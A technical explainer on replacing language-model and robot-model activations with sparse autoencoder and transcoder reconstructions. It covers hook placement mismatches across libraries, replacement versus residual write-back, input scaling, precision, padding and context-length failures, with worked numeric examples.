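# Replacing model activations with sparse autoencoder and transcoder reconstructions: hook mismatches, reconstruction failures and token pooling

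## What happens when a reconstruction replaces a model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on activations, the vectors of numbers that a larger network computes internally. It encodes each vector as a few active "features" and rebuilds an approximation of the vector from them. A transcoder is built in almost the same way, but it predicts the output of one of the larger network's components from that component's input. Researchers use both in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs.

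Researchers often replace a vector in the running model with its reconstruction. They do this to measure how much the reconstruction lost, to see how changing a feature beforehand affects the output, or to get a version of the model whose parts people can inspect. The later layers then usually compute from a vector that the original model never produced, so a result about the altered model may not hold for the original.

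### Activations and hooks

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the division of labour: attention mostly moves and combines information across token positions, while the MLP applies one nonlinear function to each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

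```
h_mid = h_in  + Attention(h_in)
h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)
```

These equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP modules have added so far.

Here, an activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token position. It can be the residual stream or the output of a single module, such as an MLP. Replacing the residual stream can corrupt everything later layers receive from that position, because they receive it only through the stream. Replacing an MLP's output changes only one of the terms added to the stream.

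A hook is a piece of code that runs when the computation reaches a named point in the model, and it can read or overwrite the activation there. According to the manual page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, a forward hook runs after a module has computed its output and can return a different output. The hook can also alter the module's input, but this doesn't affect the module's computation, which has already finished.

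### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

```
z = f(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

Each coordinate of z belongs to one feature. Row i of W_enc determines how strongly feature i responds to x. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction, scaled by z_i. The encoder subtracts the bias b_dec as a centre point, and the decoder adds it back. Some versions omit the subtraction, which is equivalent after a change to b_enc. The trained SAE, with its set of feature directions, is called a dictionary.

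The code is much longer than the activation, but almost all of its entries are zero. Each activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has 2,304 numbers. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features for that model and set the average number of active features per token to 16, 32 or 64.

Training rewards two things that pull against each other, a close reconstruction and a sparse code:

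```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)
```

S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The early choice for S was the L1 norm, which for non-negative codes is the sum of their values. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues discuss a side effect of this choice, called shrinkage, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Take a single feature with a direction of length one, and suppose its correct value on some activation is a. As a function of z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature even when it has found the right direction. The L1 penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every code value and doubling every decoder column. Trainers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

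The function f decides which features stay active, and four versions are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It usually comes with the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to drop the sparsity penalty altogether.
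- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so that some tokens get more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, because otherwise the code for one token would depend on which other tokens happened to share its batch.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature and passes it through unchanged if it lies above.

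The last three mostly avoid shrinkage, since the values that survive selection aren't pushed toward zero. None of them makes x̂ equal to x. The difference e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and most of what follows depends on what happens to it.

### The transcoder

For an SAE the input and the target are the same vector. A transcoder reads x, the input of an MLP, and its target is MLP(x). The encoder and decoder otherwise work as before, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with this loss:

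```
loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁
```

The reconstruction error is MLP(x) − TC(x), where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Comparing TC(x) with x would be a mistake even though they have the same number of dimensions, because x is the MLP's input and TC(x) approximates its output.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature influences another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, an earlier feature affects a later one through the MLP's neurons, and the strength of that effect varies from text to text. By replacing the MLPs with transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues could write an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one, at the same token, as a product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction, which is the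 same for every text because it depends only on trained weights.

### One forward pass, step by step

Suppose a researcher has an SAE for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and runs the model on a short sentence.

1. Read. The model computes as usual up to layer 12, where the hook receives the activation h at each token position.
2. Encode. The encoder turns each h into a code z.
3. Edit, if the experiment calls for it. The researcher changes z into z′, for example by setting one feature to zero. With no edit, z′ = z.
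4. Decode. The decoder computes b + Dz′, where D is short for W_dec and b for b_dec.
5. Write back. The hook hands the model a new vector h′, and all later layers compute from it.

The SAE processes each token position separately, but attention in later layers carries a change at one position to the positions after it. With a transcoder, the hook must read at the MLP's input and write at the MLP's output.

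### Two ways to write back

The fifth step hides a choice. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set out both options:

```
replacement write-back:  h′ = b + Dz′
residual write-back:     h′ = h + D(z′ − z)
```

The replacement write-back discards the reconstruction error e = h − (b + Dz), while the residual write-back adds it to the decoded vector b + Dz′, giving h + D(z′ − z). "Residual" here refers to this error, and the method works at any site, not only in the residual stream. For a transcoder, h is the MLP's true output, so the residual write-back still requires running the original MLP.

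For example, let the activation be h = (3, 1), and let the dictionary have three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both biases are zero, the encoder rows equal the feature directions, and f is TopK with k = 1. The features score 3, 1 and 2.6. TopK keeps only the first, so z = (3, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1).

| Edit to feature 1 | z′ | Replacement write-back | Residual write-back |
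|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| doubled | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 1) |
| set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

With no edit, only the residual write-back returns h exactly. The bottom row shows how this can mislead if the model's answer depends only on the second number. A researcher who sets feature 1 to zero, uses the replacement write-back and compares the result with the original model will see the second number drop from 1 to 0, and may conclude that feature 1 controls the answer. But feature 1 points along (1, 0) and contributes nothing to the second number, which dropped because the error was missing. Comparing (0, 0) with the unedited reconstruction (3, 0) would have exposed the mistake, because the second number is 0 in both.

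*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a 2026 paper on reading features from model weights, treats zeroing a feature and decoding again as equivalent to subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream. The two are equivalent only if the reconstruction error, which is the original activation minus the reconstruction, is added back to the decoded output.

The residual write-back returns h when nothing changes, and the algebra guarantees this even for a dictionary with random weights. An unchanged output therefore confirms that the hook's arithmetic is right but doesn't measure the quality of the dictionary. Keeping the error also doesn't guarantee a realistic activation after an edit because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the edited vector may still lie outside the range that the model normally produces.

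### Reading, editing and running on reconstructions

Researchers use these dictionaries in three ways, and a check that suits one can be useless for another.

Reading features does not change the model's output. The hook copies h, the encoder computes z, and the forward pass continues with the original vector. In one example in the *Usage Guide* for SAELens, an open-source library for working with SAEs, the encoder runs only after the forward pass has finished. The choice of write-back is therefore irrelevant, and the model's output cannot be used to check the features because it is the same whether they are right or wrong. An encoder will produce a code for any vector of the correct length, including one from the wrong layer, so the researcher has to examine the codes and reconstructions directly.

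Experiments that edit features should isolate the effect of the edit. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit features in image models and then turn the edited vectors back into pictures. They call decoding the edited code directly the naive approach, because errors across all dimensions would mix with the intended change. Instead, they multiply a feature's value z_i by a factor γ and add only the difference to the original vector h, which gives h′ = h + (γ − 1)z_i d_i, where d_i is the feature's direction. Practice varies even within the SAELens manual. SAELens offers a setting that adds the error back, but the manual's example for NNsight, another library for accessing model internals, zeroes the ten strongest features at each position and writes the decoded vector into the model without the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend running a null edit,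 which goes through every step without changing any feature. They also suggest comparison edits of the same size and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not affect.

The third use runs the model on the reconstructions and deliberately leaves out the error, since adding it back would restore the original vector and leave nothing to test. The original model with one or more components swapped for dictionary reconstructions is called a replacement model. The test is whether it still behaves like the original, measured for instance by how much worse it predicts the next token. Its predictions can be much worse even with a very big dictionary. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Replacing several layers at once is harder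 still because each later hook encodes an activation that earlier hooks have already changed, as the 2026 paper *ReSAE* describes.

Experiments that replace activations with reconstructions can go wrong in three ways. The hook may be at the wrong point in the model, or may pass inputs to the dictionary in a different form from those it was trained on. The reconstruction may lose something that later layers depend on. If a researcher combines features from many tokens into one value, which is called pooling, the conclusion may depend on the pooling method.

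## Is the replacement attached at the right point in the model?

A sparse autoencoder is trained on one particular vector in the model, and a transcoder on one particular input and output. Labels such as "layer 8" or "MLP output" can fit several vectors, many of which have the same width, so code that uses the wrong one usually still runs and returns plausible numbers. Sometimes the hook never runs, and the researcher studies the unmodified model without knowing it.

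With the normalisation before the MLP written in, one transformer block contains these vectors:

```
resid_pre    the residual stream entering the block
z            the attention heads' outputs, before the final projection
attn_out   = W_O z
resid_mid  = resid_pre + attn_out
x          = norm(resid_mid), the MLP's input
mlp_out    = MLP(x)
resid_post = resid_mid + mlp_out
```

The final projection matrix, W_O, combines the outputs of the separate attention heads into one vector. Most of these names come from TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, where a string identifies both the block and the vector. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* refers to z in block 5, which is the sixth block because numbering starts at zero.

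### Before or after a block

The residual stream that leaves one block is the stream that enters the next, so `resid_post` of block 7 and `resid_pre` of block 8 are the same vector. "Layer 8" could mean the stream before block 8 or after it, and the two differ by everything that block 8 adds. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, numbers the stream in yet another way. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, the names line up as follows:

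| Vector | TransformerLens | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before any block | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `hidden_states[0]` |
| After the first block | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` or `blocks.1.hook_resid_pre` | `hidden_states[1]` |
| After the last block | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` | no exact match: `hidden_states[12]` comes after the final normalisation |

A Nous Research guide loads one of the open GPT-2 Small SAEs under the identifier `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. The matching Hugging Face vector is `hidden_states[8]`, the output of block 7. A researcher who sees the 8 and hooks the output of block 8 has placed the hook one block too late. The SAELens manual notes that the two libraries use different hook names, but users have to translate between them when they extract activations from a Hugging Face model with PyTorch hooks and pass them to the SAE.

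Research papers number layers differently too. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) take the stream after each block, leave out the embeddings, and take the last vector before the final normalisation. Their measurements also help explain why an off-by-one error can go unnoticed. They subtracted each layer's mean from the residual-stream vectors of six Pythia language models, then computed the cosine similarity between vectors at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, rose with model size, so in a larger model the vector one block away is usually more similar to the right one. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses the similarity between nearby layers to save computation, by sharing one dictionary across a group of them.

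The active features can still differ from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer of a model. Many of its features were active at several layers over a large sample of text, but a much larger share were active at only one layer on an individual prompt. An SAE applied one block too late might therefore reconstruct the vector tolerably well and still give a misleading list of active features. Their experiment doesn't measure this error directly, because their SAE was trained on every layer.

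### The exchange about the GPT-2 Small SAEs

In a public exchange in 2024, a researcher who had re-evaluated two of these open GPT-2 Small SAEs reported that replacing activations with reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy loss from about 3.3 to 5.95 at layer 1 and 4.29 at layer 7. The SAEs' author had reported much smaller increases and asked whether the researcher was using the wrong hooks. The author explained that the SAEs read `resid_pre`, so layer 0 meant the embeddings and layer 1 meant the residual stream after the first block. The author considered wrong activations the most likely cause, ahead of padding tokens and a different dataset.

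The hooks were correct. The reviewer had already extracted the activations with two libraries, NNsight and TransformerLens, and found that they matched. The two researchers also got similar numbers of active features per token, which would be less likely if one of them had been reading a different vector. Their results differed because the author had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while the reviewer had tested them on longer ones. When the reviewer cut the passages to 128 tokens, they reproduced the author's results.

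A misplaced hook was a reasonable first guess, since it can cause a high loss. But an unfamiliar kind of input can too, so the loss alone was not enough to identify the cause. Comparing the activations directly could distinguish the two, and the comparison did not depend on the quality of the SAE.

### MLP and attention outputs

In GPT-2, the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises it first:

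```
resid_post = resid_mid + norm(MLP(x))
```

"MLP output" can therefore mean the vector before or after this last normalisation. The step divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so it changes the vector's direction as well as its length. If the hook is at the wrong point, the encoder receives a vector unlike those it was trained on. If the hook also writes a reconstruction of the normalised vector at the earlier point, the model normalises it a second time.

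Attention has a similar pair of candidates, z before the final projection W_O and `attn_out` after it. Each head's output has its own coordinates in z, and W_O then mixes them. TransformerLens stores z with a separate axis for the heads, so its example can switch off head 3 by setting one slice to zero. An SAE for z needs these slices joined into a single vector.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its MLP SAEs work on the MLP output after the normalisation, and its attention SAEs work on z. The most obvious hook for the MLP SAEs, directly on Gemma 2's MLP module, is wrong because it gives the output before the normalisation.

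### A transcoder hooked as if it were an SAE

A transcoder reads from one location and writes to another, but code written for SAEs provides only one location. *Sparsify Hooks*, luciaquirke's code sample for the dictionary-training library Sparsify, handles both types with a single forward hook that receives a module's input and output. The `transcode` setting determines whether the hook encodes the input, as a transcoder requires, or the output, as an SAE requires. In both cases, the hook measures the error against the module's output and replaces that output with the reconstruction.

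Someone who treats a transcoder as an SAE can go wrong at either end of the MLP:

- At the MLP's input, the hook encodes x, compares TC(x) with x, and writes TC(x) over x. The original MLP then runs on an approximation of its own output. The model computes MLP(TC(x)), which is roughly the MLP applied twice.
- At the MLP's output, the hook encodes MLP(x) and writes back TC(MLP(x)). The transcoder approximates MLP(x) only when it is given x, so this again applies something like the MLP twice.

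Suppose that x = (1, 2) and MLP(x) = (2, −1), and that the transcoder is perfect, so TC(x) = (2, −1). Its squared error is 0 against the correct target, MLP(x), but (2 − 1)² + (−1 − 2)² = 10 against x, which is twice the squared length of x. A researcher who used x as the target would discard a perfect transcoder. They could at least notice the bad score, but a researcher who only reads features gets no warning.

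"MLP input" is also ambiguous. It can mean `resid_mid`, the residual stream in the middle of the block, or x, its normalised version. A hook on the MLP module captures x. Using `resid_mid` instead is correct only if the transcoder was trained on it.

### Why the code still runs

Most of these mistakes raise no error because an encoder accepts any vector of the correct length. In GPT-2 Small, `resid_pre`, `attn_out`, `resid_mid`, x, `mlp_out` and `resid_post` all have 768 coordinates, and so does z (12 heads of 64), so a dictionary trained on any one of them will accept the others. In Gemma 2 2B, confusing z with `attn_out` does raise an error, because z has 2,048 coordinates (8 heads of 256) and `attn_out` has 2,304. Confusing the MLP output with the residual stream still raises no error, because both have 2,304.

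Software that loads a dictionary may be unable to check where it should be attached. candle_mi, a Rust interpretability library, can load Gemma Scope SAEs from files that contain weights but no configuration. It takes the layer number from the user, labels the location `resid_post`, and checks only that the shapes of the weight matrices agree with one another. Gemma 2's MLP output has the same width as its residual stream, so the library would accept an SAE for the MLP output and label it `resid_post`. If a file has a configuration but the hook name is missing, candle_mi sets the name to "unknown" and continues loading.

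Other mistakes leave the model unchanged. luciaquirke's code attaches a hook to each module whose name is on the user's list. A misspelled name matches no module and raises no error, so the model runs with its original activations. In TransformerLens, a hook function that computes a reconstruction but returns nothing leaves the activation unchanged. In SAELens, `run_with_saes` removes the SAEs after one forward pass, so later runs use the original model unless the user attaches the SAEs again.

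These errors are hard to notice in a test of reconstruction quality because they produce a perfect score. If the loss with the dictionary in place exactly equals the original loss, a disconnected hook is a far more likely explanation than a perfect dictionary.

### Hooks that the model bypasses

A hook can have the right name and still never run. PyTorch runs a module's hooks when code calls the module itself, as in `module(x)`. If the model instead calls the module's submodules one by one, it skips the module's own forward pass and hooks.

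Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran into this problem with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters that produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. It pairs a vision-language model with a smaller network, the action expert, which generates the movements. The two run layer by layer in an interleaved loop that calls each layer's submodules directly. The loop never calls the standard wrapper around the layer, `DecoderLayer.forward`, so a hook on that wrapper has no effect on the robot's movements.

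Grant and colleagues hooked the MLP output for most of their SmolVLA experiments, but hooked the full layer output, `resid_post`, in their other vision-language-action models. Hooking the MLP output works, but it changes what the intervention means. Suppose `resid_mid` is (3, 1) and the MLP adds (0, 2), so `resid_post` is (3, 3). Setting the layer output to zero gives (0, 0), which erases everything the stream carried at that position. Setting the MLP output to zero gives (3, 1), which keeps everything from earlier layers and removes only the MLP's addition.

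Zeroing any single layer of X-VLA, another of the models, reduced its success to 0% in all four task suites of LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. The corresponding experiment on SmolVLA's action expert lowered average success from 74.8% to 71.0% in one suite and from 41.2% to 19.2% in the hardest. The SmolVLA intervention was much milder, so these smaller drops don't show that SmolVLA is more robust. Grant and colleagues acknowledge the difference, noting that the rest of the residual stream passes through intact in SmolVLA, and they call the full-layer results upper bounds on a layer's importance.

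The same difference complicates one of the paper's main comparisons. The researchers recorded activations while a robot performed one task and wrote them into the model during another. The robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time with a model called π0.5 and 52.1% of the time with SmolVLA. However, the π0.5 injection replaced the full residual stream, while the SmolVLA injection replaced only MLP outputs. The paper attributes SmolVLA's lower rate to its interleaved design, which may be right, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the hook.

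Another of their experiments shows how much the location can matter within SmolVLA. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, the robot's success fell from 46 of 50 episodes to 0. They then overwrote the activations at the instruction's token positions with averages recorded under the true instruction. Overwriting the full residual stream brought success back to 44 of 50, while overwriting only the MLP outputs left it at 0. A researcher who had tried only the MLP hook could have wrongly concluded that SmolVLA does not represent the instruction at those positions.

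To edit the full stream despite the bypass, Grant and colleagues used two hooks. The first reads `resid_mid` just before the normalisation that precedes the MLP. The second sits on the MLP's output, where it can compute the layer's full output and write in whatever produces the desired result. If the target is h*, the arithmetic is:

```
new mlp_out    = h* − resid_mid
new resid_post = resid_mid + (h* − resid_mid) = h*
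```

Hooking the MLP is therefore no obstacle to a full-stream edit as long as the researcher also knows `resid_mid`.

### A no-op and a large edit

To confirm that the models' computation passed through their hooks, Grant and colleagues ran a no-op edit, which goes through the hook without changing the activation. The outputs with and without the hook had a cosine similarity of 1.0. This shows that the hook doesn't damage the computation, but not that it is connected. A hook on SmolVLA's unused wrapper would also have scored 1.0, because it would never run.

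The missing half is an edit so large that it must change the output, such as overwriting the activation with zeros or with random noise of a similar size. Each test catches faults that the other misses:

| Situation | Output unchanged by a no-op? | Output changed by a large edit? |
|---|---|---|
| The hook works at the right location | yes | yes |
| The hook never runs, or the model ignores its result | yes | no |
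| The hook damages what it writes, for example by swapping token positions | no | yes |
| The hook works at the wrong location | yes | yes |

For SmolVLA, the main experiments provide the second test. Injecting activations from another task reduced success on the intended task to 0%, so the MLP hook was clearly connected.

Both tests need a precise measure, such as the largest absolute difference between the two outputs. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a hook that halved every number in the output would still score 1.0. For a language model, the comparison should use the raw scores for every possible next token, because the top-scoring token can stay the same even when the scores change. It should also cover all token positions, because an edit to an early token after the last block can't affect the prediction at the end of the text. No attention remains at that point to carry the edit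 to later positions.

A no-op test also has to hold randomness fixed. π0.5 generates movements by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. When Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in two late layers with those from an earlier run and reused that run's noise, the model reproduced the earlier action exactly. With fresh noise, the errors in two trials were 2.18 and 3.73, more than twice the size of the action, which was 1.03. A no-op test on π0.5 with fresh noise would therefore fail even if the hook were correct.

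### The unchanged robot actions

The study's result for ACT is an example of a null result without the second test. ACT is a smaller robot-control model that takes no written instructions, and Grant and colleagues included it as a control. They injected activations from a two-armed task, passing a cube between grippers, into a two-armed insertion task. The resulting actions were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 1.0.

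ACT's actions were exactly the same with and without the injection, which suggests that the injected values never reached the output. The actions are continuous numbers, so if activations from a different task had entered the calculation, at least some digits should have changed, however robust the model. The hook may not have run, the model may not have used its result, or the actions may not depend on that location when the robot is operating. The result therefore doesn't show that ACT resists the injection that redirects the other models, or that it stores no task information at that location.

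ACT does respond to some perturbations. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made the cube task fail every time and the insertion task fail 75% of the time. Grant and colleagues therefore label the injection a no-op and state that ACT can't provide evidence about transfer between tasks. Their results table lists 0.0% for ACT and 52.1% to 99.8% for the other models, but the ACT figure is a result of where the hook was attached.

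### Checking the location itself

A hook at the wrong location passes both the no-op and the large-edit test as long as it is connected. Finding this error requires comparing the hook's activations with a known reference. For any dictionary, a researcher can run the library used to train it and the current setup on the same text, then check that the vectors match. The reviewer of the GPT-2 Small SAEs made this kind of comparison by extracting the same activations with two libraries.

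A researcher can use a transplant to tell whether a location is the residual stream or the output of a single module. They record the vectors there for every token of text A, then write them into a run on text B, which must have the same number of tokens. If the location is the residual stream, everything the later layers receive comes from text A, so the final output must match the output for text A. If the location is an MLP's output, the rest of the stream still comes from text B and the outputs will differ. The π0.5 run that reproduced an earlier action exactly is an example of a match.

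The transplant can't reveal an off-by-one error, because it works at any layer as long as the researcher records and writes activations at the same layer. If no reference activations are available, the researcher can apply the dictionary at several neighbouring locations and compare the reconstruction errors. The error should be lowest where the dictionary was trained, although the difference may be small because adjacent layers are similar.

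## Are the inputs in the form the autoencoder was trained on?

Even with the hook at the right point, the dictionary can receive vectors unlike those it was trained on. The code around the dictionary may prepare activations differently from the training code, for example by skipping a rescaling step. Or the activations may come from tokens, texts or models that the training data didn't include.

### Rescaled activations

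The typical length of an activation, called its norm, varies widely between models and layers. Many trainers therefore multiply every activation by a constant s before encoding it, so that the same training settings work in different places. A common choice is s = √d / (average norm), where d is the number of coordinates. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* offers this as the setting `expected_average_only_in`, and several of its examples use it. The full computation is then:

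```
z = f(W_enc(s·h − b_dec) + b_enc)
ĥ = (W_dec z + b_dec) / s
```

A user can forget to multiply the input by s, to divide the output by s, or both. Trainers can make both steps unnecessary by folding s into the weights. They multiply W_enc by s, divide W_dec and b_dec by s, and leave b_enc and any thresholds unchanged. The folded dictionary takes raw activations and gives the same codes. But a user who reads in its settings that training used scaled activations may apply s a second time.

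For example, a JumpReLU dictionary might have three features, one along each coordinate axis, and zero biases. Each feature fires only if its score is above 1. Training divided every activation by 10, so s = 0.1. The model produces h = (30, 8, 4).

| Input scaled? | Output scaled back? | Scores | Features that fire | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3, 0.8, 0.4 | 1 | (30, 0, 0) |
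| yes | no | 3, 0.8, 0.4 | 1 | (3, 0, 0) |
| no | yes | 30, 8, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | (300, 80, 40) |
| no | no | 30, 8, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | (30, 8, 4) |

Only the top row is correct, but the bottom row has the smallest error. Without the scale factor, features 2 and 3 cross the threshold and the reconstruction becomes perfect, but the list of active features is wrong. Omitting the scale factor rarely gives such a small error with real dictionaries. Their feature directions overlap, so the extra features usually make the reconstruction too large, and their biases suit the smaller scale. It's still worth checking the number of active features as well as the error. If training had multiplied activations by 10 instead, raw inputs would give scores ten times too small, and features that should fire would not.

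A TopK dictionary without biases would pick the same features if its input were 10 times larger, because multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change their order. With biases, the order can change because b_enc doesn't grow with the input.

Some dictionaries need more than one normalisation constant. Grant and colleagues normalised each token position separately in one of their comparisons, so a single factor for the whole dataset wouldn't reproduce their inputs. The instructions for saev, a tool for training SAEs on vision models, mention that papers from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest normalising the mean and norm of activations, but advise users to switch both off because saev's own version has a bug. The correct normalisation is the one used in that particular dictionary's training run, even if it differs from common practice.

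### Weights changed by a library

When TransformerLens loads a model, it can rewrite the weights in ways that change the activations but not the predictions. For example, GPT-2's normalisation step first subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates, so later modules never use that average. TransformerLens can remove it in advance by centring the weights that write to the residual stream. A residual-stream vector of (5, 1, 0), whose average is 2, then becomes (3, −1, −2). The normalisation step gives the same result for both vectors, but an SAE encodes them differently.

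According to SAELens, it is often best to train with `center_writing_weights` set to False. A user who later loads the model with centring on will give the SAE activations in a different form from those it was trained on.

Folding the normalisation weights changes the MLP's input but not the residual stream. A library can move the multiplication by these learned weights into the MLP's first matrix. Suppose the vector before the multiplication is (1, 2) and the learned weights are 3 and 0.5. The MLP's input is then (3, 1) without folding and (1, 2) with it. Folding is therefore harmless for a residual-stream SAE, but it can break a transcoder, which takes the MLP's input as its own.

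Comparing the model's predictions in two libraries can't reveal either change, because both changes preserve the predictions. Only a comparison of the activations can.

### Precision and batch selection

Researchers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. Between 256 and 512, they are 2 apart.

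Rounding matters most near a threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.002 and a score of 1.003. In 32-bit precision it fires with a value of 1.003. In bfloat16 both numbers round to 1, so the score no longer exceeds the threshold and the feature's value drops to zero. With plain ReLU, a small rounding error in the score changes the feature's value only slightly. Training can suffer too, and SAELens reports that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, for reasons its developers don't know.

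Users of BatchTopK dictionaries may also mistakenly keep the batch rule from training instead of switching to a fixed threshold, so the features kept for a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose the rule keeps an average of two features per token, and a batch contains token A, with scores 5, 4 and 3, and token B, with scores 2, 1 and 0.5. The rule keeps the top four scores, so A gets three features and B gets one. If a user runs the same rule on each token alone, each gets two.

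A fixed threshold of 1.5 would give A three features and B one in any batch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe the switch as a conversion to a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all features. SAELens saves BatchTopK dictionaries in that form automatically, but someone who loads raw training weights into their own code has to convert them. The conversion also makes the dictionary more sensitive to scale, because the converted version compares scores with a fixed number that is correct only at the training scale, whereas the batch rule compares them only with one another.

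### The first token and padding

Even with correct preprocessing, some positions need separate treatment. Many language models expect a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of the text. Its activation often has a much larger norm than those of later tokens, and in many models the activation at the first position has a large norm whichever token is there.

One such position can distort an estimate of the scale factor. Suppose the first token has a norm of 3,000 and every other token has a norm of 100. The average norm is then about 123 over passages of 128 tokens, but 390 over passages of 10 tokens. A user who re-estimates the factor on short prompts would scale every ordinary token to less than a third of its intended size. Leaving out the first position gives an average of 100 in both cases.

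A dictionary's ability to reconstruct BOS depends on how its trainers assembled the text. In an example from SAELens, each 128-token passage starts with BOS, and an end-of-sequence token separates documents within a passage. BOS can therefore appear only at the first position, and many documents begin partway through a passage. The trainers may also have removed special tokens before training. Vision models raise the same issue because many of them add a summary token to the tokens for image patches. The saev library has a setting that trains the dictionary on the patch tokens and not the summary token, so the dictionary may reconstruct the summary token poorly.

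Padding extends the shorter texts in a batch to the length of the longest. If a batch contains one text of 20 tokens and one of 100, 80 of its 200 positions are padding. The model still computes vectors at those positions and the encoder encodes them, so 40% of an average over the whole batch would come from padding. If the padding comes after the text, leaving those positions out of the average fixes this. If it comes before, the script must also mask the padding from attention. It must also number the real tokens from zero, because otherwise GPT-2 would give the first token of the short text the position embedding of the eighty-first.

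### Contexts longer than those in training

The 2024 exchange about the GPT-2 Small SAEs traced the high loss to passages longer than the 128 tokens used in training. Anders (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, followed up by testing the same kind of SAEs, one for each layer's residual stream. The test used 100,000 tokens from the SAEs' training dataset, OpenWebText, in passages of 1,024 tokens. It measured the reconstruction error, the number of active features, and the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the activation at each position.

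All three measures looked reasonable up to position 128 and then grew sharply, especially in the early layers. The final layer's SAE worked until about position 200, while the layer 0 SAE failed soon after 128. All the text came from the training dataset, so an unfamiliar subject or style can't explain the failure.

Anders also tested the SAEs on two sets of questions. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage, and the unmodified GPT-2 Small answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Replacing an early layer with its reconstruction did little harm, while replacing a late one lowered accuracy noticeably. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and then has to fill in a missing word, so the prompts are much longer. The unmodified model answered 41.9% of 1,000 of these questions correctly. Here the order of the layers was reversed. Replacing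 an early layer reduced accuracy to near zero, while replacing a later one kept about two-thirds of the original accuracy.

A scale problem is an unlikely cause, because norms were only slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones. The position vectors are a better candidate, at least for layer 0. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. The layer-0 SAE takes just this sum as input and was trained only on positions up to 128. Anders thought this accounted for most of that SAE's errors but doubted that it explained the errors in later layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is only a small part of them. One could test this by encoding the token's vector without its position vector, then adding the position vector to the reconstruction.

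These were early SAEs with unusually short training passages. The prepared datasets that SAELens lists have passages of 128 to 8,192 tokens, and its manual recommends longer passages for better SAEs, although they slow training. A dictionary trained on 8,192-token passages wouldn't fail at position 129 for this reason. The safe test length still has to come from the dictionary's own training settings.

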